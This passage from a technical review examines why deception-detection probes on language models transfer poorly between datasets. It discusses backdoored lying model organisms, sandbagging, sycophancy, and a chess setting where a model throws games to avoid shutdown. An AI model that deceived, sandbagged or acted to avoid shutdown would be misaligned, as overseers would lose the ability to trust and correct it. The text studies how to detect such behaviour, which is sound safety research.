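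The evidence was best for the gender organisms, so Cooney and colleagues tested them further with tasks where gender matters but isn't mentioned. One task was translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier organism trained to believe that the user is male assumed so in 49 percent of cases. The new organisms assumed the gender they had been trained on 60 percent of the time with one Qwen model and 78 percent with the other. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100 percent, since a good answer doesn't always depend on gender.

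Missing beliefs can lower a probe's score even if the probe works perfectly well. Suppose a fraction q of the supposed lies are not lies, and the probe scores them like honest replies. An AUROC of A on real lies then becomes

(1 − q)A + q/2.

If mislabeling alone explained the Apollo-style probe's fall from 0.91 to 0.75, 39 percent of the supposed lies would have to be mislabeled. The same calculation gives 32 percent for the Did-You-Lie probe and 72 percent for the unrelated-questions classifier. All three detectors were tested on the same organisms, so the mislabeled share should be the same for each, and missing beliefs can't be the whole explanation for the drop. The chain-of-thought check should also have kept that share small, if the written reasoning reflects what the model computes.

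For the earlier organisms, q could be anything up to 1. A probe may score 0.5 on one of them because it failed to detect lies or because there were no lies to detect. It may also score high because it detected the phrase that triggers a trained response. Transfer scores for these organisms are weak evidence about which feature a probe detects until someone tests the organisms' beliefs separately.

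Such tests also have a drawback, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the only model organisms that pass are those whose lies can be detected in at least one setting. Lies that leave no sign in the chain of thought are excluded from the data.

### Having the original model read the transcripts

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) included two kinds of model trained to misbehave in Liars' Bench. Gender-Secret hides its knowledge of the user's gender, and Soft-Trigger gives false answers when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase, such as a greeting. According to Al Zami and colleagues, at the benchmark's usual cut-off, probes trained on instructed pairs have a balanced accuracy near chance on most of its seven datasets. On the Llama version of Gender-Secret, the benchmark's probe has an AUROC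 of 0.45, slightly below the chance level of 0.5.

Al Zami and colleagues added a control that any study of organisms could use. They also ran each organism's transcripts through the original model, which had never learned to lie in this way, and scored its activations. If the original model's activations separate the lies from the honest replies equally well, the text alone is enough to tell them apart, and the score is not evidence about the organism's internal state.

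Soft-Trigger failed this control. On two Llama versions, their knowledge direction (built from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can) scored 0.943 and 0.940 in the organisms, but also 0.937 on both in the original model. The trigger phrase is in the prompt, so it is available to the original model too.

Results were better on Gender-Secret. On Llama, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the organism and 0.629 in the original model, so most of the signal depends on what fine-tuning changed. But random directions reached 0.824 in the organism, and on Mistral the same method scored only 0.440. The lies and the honest replies also answer questions on different topics. Fine-tuning on conversations about gender might make that topic more prominent in the activations, so that a direction could separate the lies from the honest replies by topic. Comparison with the original model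 wouldn't reveal this, because the original model lacks the added prominence.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject does leave marks of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 organisms with the models they came from by averaging the difference in their activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences still revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words decoded from the differences included "culinary". Adding the differences to an organism's activations made it write text resembling its training data.

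Whether a probe can use such a trace depends on where the honest examples come from. If the organism wrote both the lies and the honest replies, a trace that is the same in every response raises or lowers all the scores equally and can't affect the AUROC. If the lies come from the organism and the honest replies from another model, the trace separates them without any representation of lying. *Telling FIBS* uses the second design, with one lying model and one honest one, so matching the text of the two models' transcripts doesn't remove the problem.

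*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested probes on five models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. The probes separated the models' honest and dishonest conditions with an AUROC 0.162 to 0.275 higher than in the untuned models. Four of the five probes also scored above 0.99 when trained on TruthfulQA and tested on the MMLU exam. Such results are hard to interpret because a trace of the fine-tuning could carry over between the two tests as well as a general feature would. The paper warns that the improvement may reflect such a trace.

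In the 2025 study, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes also made the model learn the intended behavior less well.

### Fine-tuning the detector instead

Narrow training data also causes problems for detectors other than linear probes. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which the detectors were entire language models. The lies were prompted, so the fine-tuning changed the detectors, not the models that lied.

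In one of the study's 12 settings, a chess program learns that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, and it picks a losing move. In another, a model chooses an answer because it has a star beside it, then explains the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models as detectors, training them on half the types of lie and testing them on the other half.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untuned model. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. These detectors could use any computation the model is capable of, so the failure can't come from restricting a probe to one direction in one layer. The formulas for linear probes don't apply to them, but the basic inference does, because any classifier can learn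 a cue that works only in its training data.

Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could read ASCII art worked well on the chess lies, in which models also claim to be unable to do something. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Their labels were also uncertain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 checked them, and 46 percent changed for one kind of sycophancy. Some of the models may also have been unable to report what they had done. If a model followed the star without representing that it had done so, no number of examples can teach it to confess to it.

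### Which studies tested both directions?

Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on single types of lie and tested them on the others, but they discuss the chess result in only one direction. For Llama, Al Zami and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between every pair of six sets of prompted or instructed lies, and 6 of the 30 scores were below chance. Like Cooney and colleagues, they used the organisms' lies only as test data. Liars' Bench also includes a probe trained on the benchmark's own data as an upper bound on performance.

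*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) did measure transfer in both directions between fine-tuned models, though not for lying. It studied models that hide a secret word, and trained probes to identify which of five words it was. It trained a probe under each of 16 combinations of fine-tuning and prompting, and tested it under all the others. The probes transferred well across many of these combinations, so a probe can read a fine-tuned secret under conditions it wasn't trained on. But a probe that identifies the word doesn't necessarily detect that the model is hiding it.

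The missing test is to train a probe on a model organism's own lies and apply it to prompted lies. In Luikham's results, probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better to instructed lies than the reverse. Probes trained on an organism's lies might show the same pattern, since those lies are also told without an instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues recommend training detectors on many different organisms, which would supply the scores for this test. A probe trained on only one organism might learn the topic of that organism's lies, and would then fail on prompted lies even if both kinds of lie share a feature.

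## Does failed transfer mean the model has no shared concept?

A probe trained on lies can fail on sycophancy even if the model has a concept that covers both. Many directions can separate the classes of a single dataset, and training finds only one. A different direction might have worked on both datasets.

Suppose deceptive replies in dataset A are higher than honest ones by 2 on a deception feature and by 4 on a template feature, so δ_A = (2, 4). In dataset B they are also higher by 2 on the deception feature but lower by 1 on the template feature, so δ_B = (2, −1). All variances are 1. The best probes are w_A = (2, 4) and w_B = (2, −1), and w_A·δ_B = 2×2 − 4×1 = 0. Both transfer scores are therefore 0.5, even though a probe that used only the deception feature would score 0.921 on both datasets. Training on A doesn't find that probe because also using the template feature raises the score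 on A to 0.999.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a related result for a simple network that processes colored shapes. A probe trained to tell red squares from red circles transfers to blue shapes to the extent that the difference between the average square and the average circle points the same way for both colors. Transfer therefore compares two particular directions, and a third direction might still separate both datasets when the transfer score is 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues found that the training prompts largely determine which direction a deception probe learns. Other prompts might therefore have produced a probe that transferred.

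### Training on every domain together

Ying and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to infer separate representations from failed transfer. To test the inference, they trained one probe on all their domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. It even worked on sycophancy, where probes trained on the truth types had scored close to chance. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

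Such a direction is only weak evidence that the datasets share a concept. Suppose two datasets have nothing in common, with δ_A = (4, 0) and δ_B = (0, 4). Each probe has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own dataset and 0.5 on the other. A probe trained on both datasets has direction (1, 1), which gives a separation of 4/√2 = 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.977 on each, even though it only adds two unrelated detectors together. With thousands of activation dimensions and only a handful of datasets, some direction will almost always rank every dataset's classes better than chance.

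A better test leaves one dataset out of the training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this with probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth gave better transfer than training on TruthfulQA alone in all five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC rose by 0.42 on science questions and by 0.33 on commonsense questions. A probe that only combined unrelated detectors, one for each training dataset, wouldn't do better on a new dataset, so the training datasets must have something in common with the new one. That could still be a format, since the science and commonsense sets are both multiple-choice.

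The same paper describes failed transfer as a problem "of orientation, not of absence". Its main example is HaluEval, a collection of accurate and made-up answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. But the 0.99 shows only that something separates the accurate answers from the made-up ones. The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was 0.08, so the HaluEval probe may have found a cue unrelated to what the TruthfulQA probe detects.

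Varied training data doesn't always help much, either, as the fine-tuned lie detectors from Anthropic showed.

### Removing the general directions

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate general and domain-specific directions. Their procedure works by repeatedly removing whatever a probe has found:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and record its direction.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along this direction, then train a new probe on what remains. The new direction is perpendicular to the old one. Repeat this several times.
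3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share information, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
4. Train a probe on one domain at a time, using what is left.

The first direction from step 1 had an accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four directions also did well across the domains, although all five are perpendicular to one another. A probe could have used any of the five, which is direct evidence that the data don't determine a unique direction.

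The directions from step 4 were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on most others. They failed to transfer partly because the earlier steps had already removed what the domains share. Their accuracy within each domain is more informative, because it shows how much remained for a probe to find. Some of what remained may not concern truth, though. Ying and colleagues count any direction that separates true from false statements as a truth direction, and a language model wrote most of the statements. If it tended to phrase false empirical claims in a particular way, that phrasing would also produce a domain-specific "truth" direction.

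### Erasing one domain at a time

To find directions that only some domains share, Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label, while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·δ) δ,

where μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the class means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best probe. This shifts every activation along δ until its score on w equals the average score. The class means then coincide, so no linear probe can beat chance on the erased domain, apart from sampling error.

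The researchers erased one truth type, trained new probes on the others, and recomputed the transfer matrix. Suppose a probe for definitional statements uses two directions, one shared with logical and empirical statements and the other shared with fictional statements. Erasing the logical truth type removes the first direction. A new definitional probe can still separate true definitional statements from false ones and still transfers to fictional statements, but it no longer transfers to empirical ones. The failures therefore show which truth types depended on the same direction.

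The actual results fit this pattern. Probes for the remaining truth types kept their perfect scores on their own domains but failed completely on some other domains while still transferring well to the rest. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. Neither a single truth direction shared by all domains nor a set of entirely separate directions can explain this.

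Before the erasure, these probes had transferred to one another almost perfectly. So a model can have domain-specific directions even when transfer scores are high, and a general direction even when they are low.

### Choosing which components a probe may use

If a probe fails to transfer because it learned the wrong direction, limiting the directions it can learn might help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, tested this on transfer from role-play to insider trading and sandbagging.

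Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role-play activations vary most, called components, and kept the top 100. They then trained probes on the sandbagging data using only these components. These probes did far better on that data than ordinary role-play probes. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the information needed to detect deception is present, but that the role-play probe combines it in the wrong way. The sandbagging score may overstate how much of this information is present, because the topic of a question also correlates with the label in that data.

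Next, they searched for a better set of components. Starting with none, the search adds whichever component most improves the score on the test dataset, and stops when no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always come from the role-play data, but the choice of components uses labels from the test dataset. The search settled on about 15 components for the trading bot's report to its boss and 14 for sandbagging:

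| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components with test labels nearly closes the gap, but it could do so even if role-play and sandbagging had no feature in common. Suppose deceptive test examples are higher by 1 on each of four components, and the role-play probe's weights on them are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The weights cancel, so the probe scores 0.5. If the search keeps only the two components whose weights happen to have the right sign, the score rises to 0.841. With 100 components, about half would have the right sign by chance. Yoo and Skapars evaluated each choice on test examples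 that weren't used in the search. This guards against fitting noise in particular examples, but not against selecting components whose signs are right by chance. They describe the result as an upper bound on transfer.

The version that uses a language model avoids the problem because the model never saw the test datasets. It read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described what distinguished them, and rated how well the distinction would carry over to other settings. The 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs closed 78 percent of the gap for the insider trading report, but only 25 percent for sandbagging. Their descriptions tended to be more abstract than those of the components the role-play probe weighted most. These results are reasonable evidence that role-play and insider trading share something an ordinary probe misses,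 but much weaker evidence that role-play and sandbagging do.

A probe trained on role-play scored below chance on sandbagging, even though it was limited to the components that best separate the classes in the sandbagging dataset. Components can be informative in both datasets and still need opposite weights, so finding informative components doesn't guarantee transfer.

### Persona directions

Mahadik and Skapars limited the choice of direction in another way, without using either dataset's labels. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The questions were about what to disclose, for example when handing a project to someone else. They averaged the activations for each character into one vector, then used principal component analysis to find a few directions along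 which the characters differ most. The main direction cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant was close to the honest group.

They then reduced every dataset example to its projections onto the top three directions and trained probes on those three numbers. Most transfer scores were higher than those of probes trained on the full activations. The largest gains were on pairs where transfer had been poor, including pairs from the two clusters of sycophancy datasets. Some scores on held-out examples from the training dataset fell. We would expect both changes if the probes on the full activations had been using cues that work in only one dataset.

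A combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved transfer between deception and sycophancy. This suggests that the two behaviors share something a probe can use, even though ordinary probes transfer poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars compared the method with random directions and with the main directions of each training dataset, to check whether the gains came only from using fewer dimensions. But they had tried several families of characters before settling on these. If they chose the family that transferred best, the gains would be somewhat inflated.

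The characters can also introduce their own cues. A direction built from similar characters ranked false denials of knowledge as more honest than truthful replies. A persona direction that improves transfer on average can therefore still fail badly on a particular kind of lie.

### Several dimensions and varied styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, by Kumar, gives the clearest case of transfer failing because the training data was narrow. Probes trained on neutrally worded answers were nearly perfect on similar answers, but did much worse when the model used other styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average score over eight styles was 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were 0.759 and 0.979.

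The model was the same before and after, so it must already have represented some difference between honest and deceptive answers in the new styles. Someone who saw only the 0.485 result might have concluded that the model represents lying differently when it answers in a pirate style. The difference it represents may still be the instruction to lie, which was present in every style.

Kumar also argues that deception isn't a single direction, because probes limited to one principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five or more recovered the signal. This confuses a single direction with a single principal component. A linear probe that uses 50 components still combines them into one score, so it has one direction. The result shows that this direction differs from the component along which activations vary most, but not that detecting deception requires several scores.

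Kumar ran permutation tests, comparing each dimension with what shuffled labels would produce, and found none that was individually significant in any domain tested. The signal seems to be spread across many dimensions that each contribute weakly. That would help explain why probes transfer poorly, because many combinations of these dimensions can score well on a narrow training set, but only some will work on other datasets.

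### Shared attention heads

Another approach is to study which parts of the model produce each behavior, rather than probe directions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, by Pandey, compared the attention heads involved in sycophancy and in factual lying in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In the sycophancy task, the user states what they believe is the answer to a trivia question and asks whether they are correct. In the factual lying task, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. For both, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt changes when the claim is false instead of true. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the tasks shared between 40 and 87 percent of their top heads.

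Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B by setting their output to zero. The model's rate of agreeing with users who were wrong rose from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Silencing other heads with outputs of similar size had a much smaller effect on the model's preference for agreeing. Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's error and that the shared heads help keep it from agreeing.

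If both tasks depended on the same heads, silencing those heads should have made the model worse at judging statements, but its accuracy didn't change. Other heads may compensate, or the shared heads may respond to false statements without affecting the judgment. The heads also don't play the same role in every model. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong user before the intervention, silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent, which is what guessing gives on true-or-false questions, so it doesn't show that the model's knowledge was intact.

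Two tasks can also share heads without sharing a direction, because one head can write different vectors for different inputs. In Pandey's results, agreeing with opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" involves many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. Some overlap is also generic, since unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment shared heads at four to seven times the chance rate, compared with usually more than 12 times the chance rate for sycophancy and lying.

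### Can shared heads explain the failed probes?

Pandey's explanation could reconcile the shared heads with the poor transfer Ying and colleagues found between truth and sycophancy. In this explanation, ordinary probes learn task-specific features as well as shared ones, so their directions end up almost perpendicular. The difference of class means is supposed to capture only the shared part, and transfer from sycophancy to lying reached 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B.

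The explanation is plausible, but the 0.83 doesn't support it. According to the appendix, the probe with that score was a logistic regression on the full activations, which should have failed if the explanation were right. A difference of class means can also pick up cues.

The amount of sharing also doesn't predict transfer very well:

| Model | Top heads shared | Cosine between directions | AUROC, sycophancy to lying |
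|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B has the highest cosine similarity and by far the lowest transfer. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that similar directions and a majority of shared heads don't guarantee good transfer.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey read the activations before the model answered, and labeled each prompt by whether the user was wrong. A probe trained on those labels detects a false claim, whether or not the model goes on to agree with it. Ying and colleagues read the activations during the reply, and included only sycophantic cases where the model had switched its answer. A model could represent the user's claim as false while processing the prompt, but no longer represent its own answer as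 false by the time it agrees with the user.

Another of Pandey's experiments fits this explanation. Training Mistral-7B to correct mistaken users cut its sycophancy rate from 28 to 2 percent, but transfer from sycophancy to lying hardly changed (0.844 before, 0.836 after). If the probe detects the user's mistake, it should keep working when the model stops giving in. Probing both the prompt and the reply in the same conversations would show whether the signal fades between them.

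### High transfer without a shared concept

Good transfer doesn't prove that the model has a single concept either. Two datasets can share a cue, as they did in *Rift*, where one prompt template was enough to explain perfect transfer. Adding more datasets makes this explanation less likely only if the new ones lack the cue. Kumar's eight styles changed the wording of the answers a great deal, but they all kept the instruction to lie.

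The model may not use a direction even if that direction detects falsehood in every domain. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct answer. Then they steered the model along one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones.

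On average, the domain-specific directions increased the log-probability difference by 0.05, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7 percent. Both effects were larger on questions where the model was already confident of the correct answer. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the wrong one more.

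These effects are small, and the test favors directions taken from factual data. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have steered badly because it included some of the sycophancy direction. Ying and colleagues also suggest that general directions may just be mixtures of domain-specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting what the model does. The example with δ_A = (4, 0) and δ_B = (0, 4) illustrates the same possibility, since the joint probe detects both kinds of deception although the model has no feature common to both.

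## How can other causes be ruled out and the feature identified?

Two probes can use the same feature and still transfer unequally, for instance because one was trained on fewer examples or noisier labels. Some of these causes produce the same pair of scores that a cue would, so it makes sense to check for them first.

### Training-set size and label noise

A small training set gives a poor estimate of the probe direction. Suppose A and B contain the same deception feature, with deceptive examples higher by 2 along it, and the activations have variance 1 in each of 100 directions. The only difference is that A has 50 examples per class and B has 5,000. A difference of class means from n examples per class has an estimation error with variance 2/n in every direction, so the probe's separation on either dataset is about

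4 / √(4 + 100 × 2/n).

That is 1.41 for the probe trained on A and 1.99 for the probe trained on B. The A-to-B score is therefore 0.841 and the B-to-A score is 0.920, although neither dataset contains a cue. Normalization widens the gap, because A's poor probe also has a low score on A itself, which is the diagonal score for A. Normalized transfer is 0.71 from A to B and 1.41 from B to A.

In *How Much is Left?*, training set size may partly explain the uneven transfer. Probes for remaining length transferred badly from synthetic counting tasks, which had 301 training examples each, while most of the natural-text datasets had between 7,473 and 10,000. But size can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama, the probe trained on OpenThoughts, a natural-text dataset with at most 800 training examples, still beat the baseline on both synthetic tasks.

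More data can also reduce transfer slightly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on instructed lies and tested them on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the others. As the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, scores on instructed lies kept rising. Transfer scores held steady up to about 560 transcripts, then fell by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Making the probe 25 times larger raised transfer scores by 0.030.

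Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra data helps the probe fit details specific to the training lies, such as traces of the system prompt. Probes given the model's word probabilities but not its activations showed no comparable decline, which fits this explanation. The larger training set can therefore transfer better or worse than the smaller one.

Cutting both datasets to the same size is a useful check, but comparing them at only one size isn't enough. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), a readout with one feature beat a probe with 512 features in a pilot with 64 prompts, but lost to it once there were 100 prompts for training. The paper counts one method's lead over another as evidence about the model only if the lead persists as the data grow, and the same rule would suit transfer asymmetry.

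Random label errors usually lower transfer scores more when the noisier dataset is used for testing than when it is used for training. If a fraction ε of B's labels are wrong, a probe whose true AUROC on B is a scores ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With 10 percent errors, an A-to-B score of 0.95 drops to 0.86. The B-to-A score stays at 0.95 if B has enough examples to average out the errors, but with few examples the errors also make B's probe worse.

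To check whether label errors explain the gap, researchers can flip the same share of A's labels and see whether the gap closes. Flipping only training labels, as *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) does with images, isolates the effect on the probe direction. This check doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern, because a probe can learn the pattern as a cue.

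### Layer, tokens and probe design

The choice of layer can favor either dataset. In Luikham's results, probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones scored at chance at layer 20 but 0.873 at layer 35. The choice of tokens favors whichever dataset has its evidence at those tokens. Researchers can check both effects by filling in the transfer matrix at every layer and choosing tokens by the same rule in every dataset.

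The design of the probe matters too. Bajwa and Poesio combined two estimators, difference of means and logistic regression, with different ways of pooling the tokens. All five resulting probes learned from the same instructed pairs at the same layer:

| Probe | Held-out instructed pairs | AI Liar | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
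| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

The role-play scores differ by as much as 0.15, more than many of the asymmetries that researchers try to explain. Scores on the held-out pairs do not predict transfer, since the probe with the lowest held-out score comes second on role-play. Difference of means transfers to role-play better than logistic regression when the probes use the last token, but worse when they use all tokens.

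Results from other studies support using difference of means. In *U-Space* (2026), which used probes to predict whether answers are correct, it lost 1.4 to 4.1 points of AUROC in transfer, while some other trained probes lost 9.8 to 22.1. Alpman and Altun found that choosing the penalty by performance on the training task makes it too weak for transfer between models. If the same holds between datasets, tuning each row of the matrix separately could create an asymmetry. A simple check is to fill in the matrix once with a fixed penalty and once with difference of means, which has no penalty to tune. An asymmetry that appears with only one design may still be real, as with the detectors in *HACKTRACE*, but it depends on that design as well as the data.

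### Ceilings and near-duplicates

Scores near 1.0 can hide an asymmetry, as in *Rift*, and only harder test examples will reveal it. If only one of the two datasets is easy enough to produce such scores, the raw gap favors the probe trained on the harder dataset, because that probe is tested on the easier one.

When near-duplicates with the same label are split between the training and test sets, the diagonal score is too high and normalized transfer to that dataset looks too low. Near-duplicates with opposite labels lower the diagonal score and make transfer look too high. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) used paired training data in which the two versions of an example were nearly identical but had opposite labels. Splitting the data at random gave a held-out accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below chance, while keeping each pair together gave 0.56.

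Instructed pairs can have the same problem, because the same fact appears under an honest and a deceptive prompt. The raw transfer scores are unaffected unless the two datasets share facts or scenarios. Researchers can avoid both problems by assigning each fact or scenario to either training or testing and keeping that assignment across all datasets.

### A score of 0.98 that may mean little

Yen's main result is a warning about high transfer scores. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a passage into separate claims. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies that each contained one wrong year, and told it to split each biography into claims, correcting any errors as it went. The model copied the wrong year into some claims and restored the right one from memory in others.

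Yen then trained a probe on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset in which some passages contradict what the model learned in training. The probe's training data included no biographies. At layer 28, the final layer, the probe separated 108 claims with the right year from 62 with the wrong year, with an AUROC of 0.98. This seems to be strong evidence that the model represents both kinds of conflict in the same way.

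But the middle 95 percent of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. Sampling noise from the small number of claims would only give a band of about 0.41 to 0.59. A better explanation is that the activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the two classes differ along some of them. If the activations vary equally in k directions and the best probe has a separation of D, a random direction typically has a separation of about D/√k. With D = 4 and k = 4,096, the random band would run only from 0.47 to 0.53. With the same D, a band of 0.09 to 0.91 corresponds to k of about 17. Yen suspects that high-variance directions are responsible, but did not test this.

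The classes were also very easy to separate. Probes trained directly on the biography claims scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer. They even scored 1.00 on a control where the only task was to identify which of two versions of a biography a claim came from.

Yen tested 21 layers, and the transferred probe's scores on these claims ranged from 0.28 at layer 13 to 0.98 at layer 28. Testing so many layers makes it likely that one will stand out by chance. Yen therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing random directions:

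| How the random directions vary | Adjusted p, conflicts against ordinary claims | Adjusted p, right year against wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in every direction | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Like the NQ-Swap activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Like the biography activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The second row seems the fairest comparison for a transferred probe, because the probe's direction came from NQ-Swap activations. The probe passes that test at layer 28. Its score there was also about the same whether or not the claim ended with the year, and was only 0.665 on a contrast where the model recalled facts without contradicting the passage. So there may be a shared signal at layer 28. However, before running these comparisons, Yen had required the probe to beat them at half or more of the layers, and it did not. Choosing a layer by accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap examples, as is usual, would also have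 missed layer 28, since that accuracy was higher at layer 20, where the transfer score was 0.63.

Yen also generated the claims five more times and got very similar scores at each layer. Any fixed direction gives similar scores on similar data, so this stability isn't evidence that the probe detects conflict.

This also applies to labels that aren't about memory. The width of the random band depends on the activations and the difference between the classes, and deception datasets are often just as small, repetitive and easy to separate. On Liars' Bench's false denials of knowledge, random directions scored as high as 0.926. The band can also be narrow, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where random directions used to separate MASK prompts from ordinary chat scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. Only the spread of such scores is informative. Their average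 is always about 0.5, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

Transfer scores from different columns are therefore hard to compare without their bands. In Yen's data, 0.98 is about 3 standard deviations from the average random separation, while in a column with a band of 0.45 to 0.55, a score of 0.60 would be about 4 standard deviations from the average.

### Random bands, shuffled labels and bootstraps

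To build a random band for one column of the matrix, researchers can follow these steps:

1. Take the test activations from the layer and tokens that the probe uses.
2. Draw about 2,000 random directions. To make them vary like a dataset's activations, subtract the average activation from each example, multiply each result by a random number from a bell curve, and add them up.
3. Compute the AUROC of each direction on the test examples, and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.
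4. For a p-value, count the random directions that score at least as far from 0.5 as the probe does, add one, and divide by the number of directions plus one.

A shuffled-label null measures how well a probe transfers when its training labels carry no information. Researchers shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe, and test it on the other dataset with the true labels. For paired data, they swap labels within pairs to keep the pairing intact. The test needs many shuffles. Yen's 100 shuffles could not give a p-value below about 0.01, which the correction for 21 layers raises to 0.21, so even a perfect probe would have failed at the 0.05 threshold. Passing would have required at least 420 shuffles. A matrix with six datasets has 30 transfer scores, so correcting for all of them requires at least 600 shuffles, even at a single layer.

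A third comparison replaces the language model with a randomly initialized one of the same design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained sentiment probes on such models, and only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better. If a probe transfers equally well in a random model, the text alone is enough to explain the score.

These comparisons test whether a single transfer score is surprising. To test whether two scores differ, researchers can bootstrap the difference between them. They split each dataset into training and test examples, draw whole scenarios with replacement from each part, retrain both probes, and subtract one transfer score from the other. Repeating this 2,000 times gives a 95 percent interval for the difference. Without retraining, the interval would reflect only the choice of test examples, even though each dataset also supplies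 the training data for one of the two scores.

When one class is much smaller than the other, the two should be sampled separately, as *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does for some of its AUROCs. This also works for normalized transfer if the diagonals are recomputed in each repetition too.

### Testing a suspected cue

If an asymmetry survives these checks and normalization, the next step is to name a suspected cue. Leask and Al Moubayed describe a method that may help. It rewrites a probe direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations without losing performance. A researcher could then read the corresponding texts and look for what they have in common.

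Researchers should then use the suspected cause to predict the results in particular cells, and write those predictions down before measuring them. If a probe trained on instructed lies detects an order in the prompt, it should transfer well to other datasets with such orders and poorly to lies told without them. Adding a harmless order to the prompts for honest replies should also raise the replies' scores. Plausible explanations can fail such tests. Alpman and Altun predicted in advance that logistic probes transfer badly between models because they put weight outside the directions covered by the sentences used to align the models. They found a correlation of 0.01 and dropped the idea.

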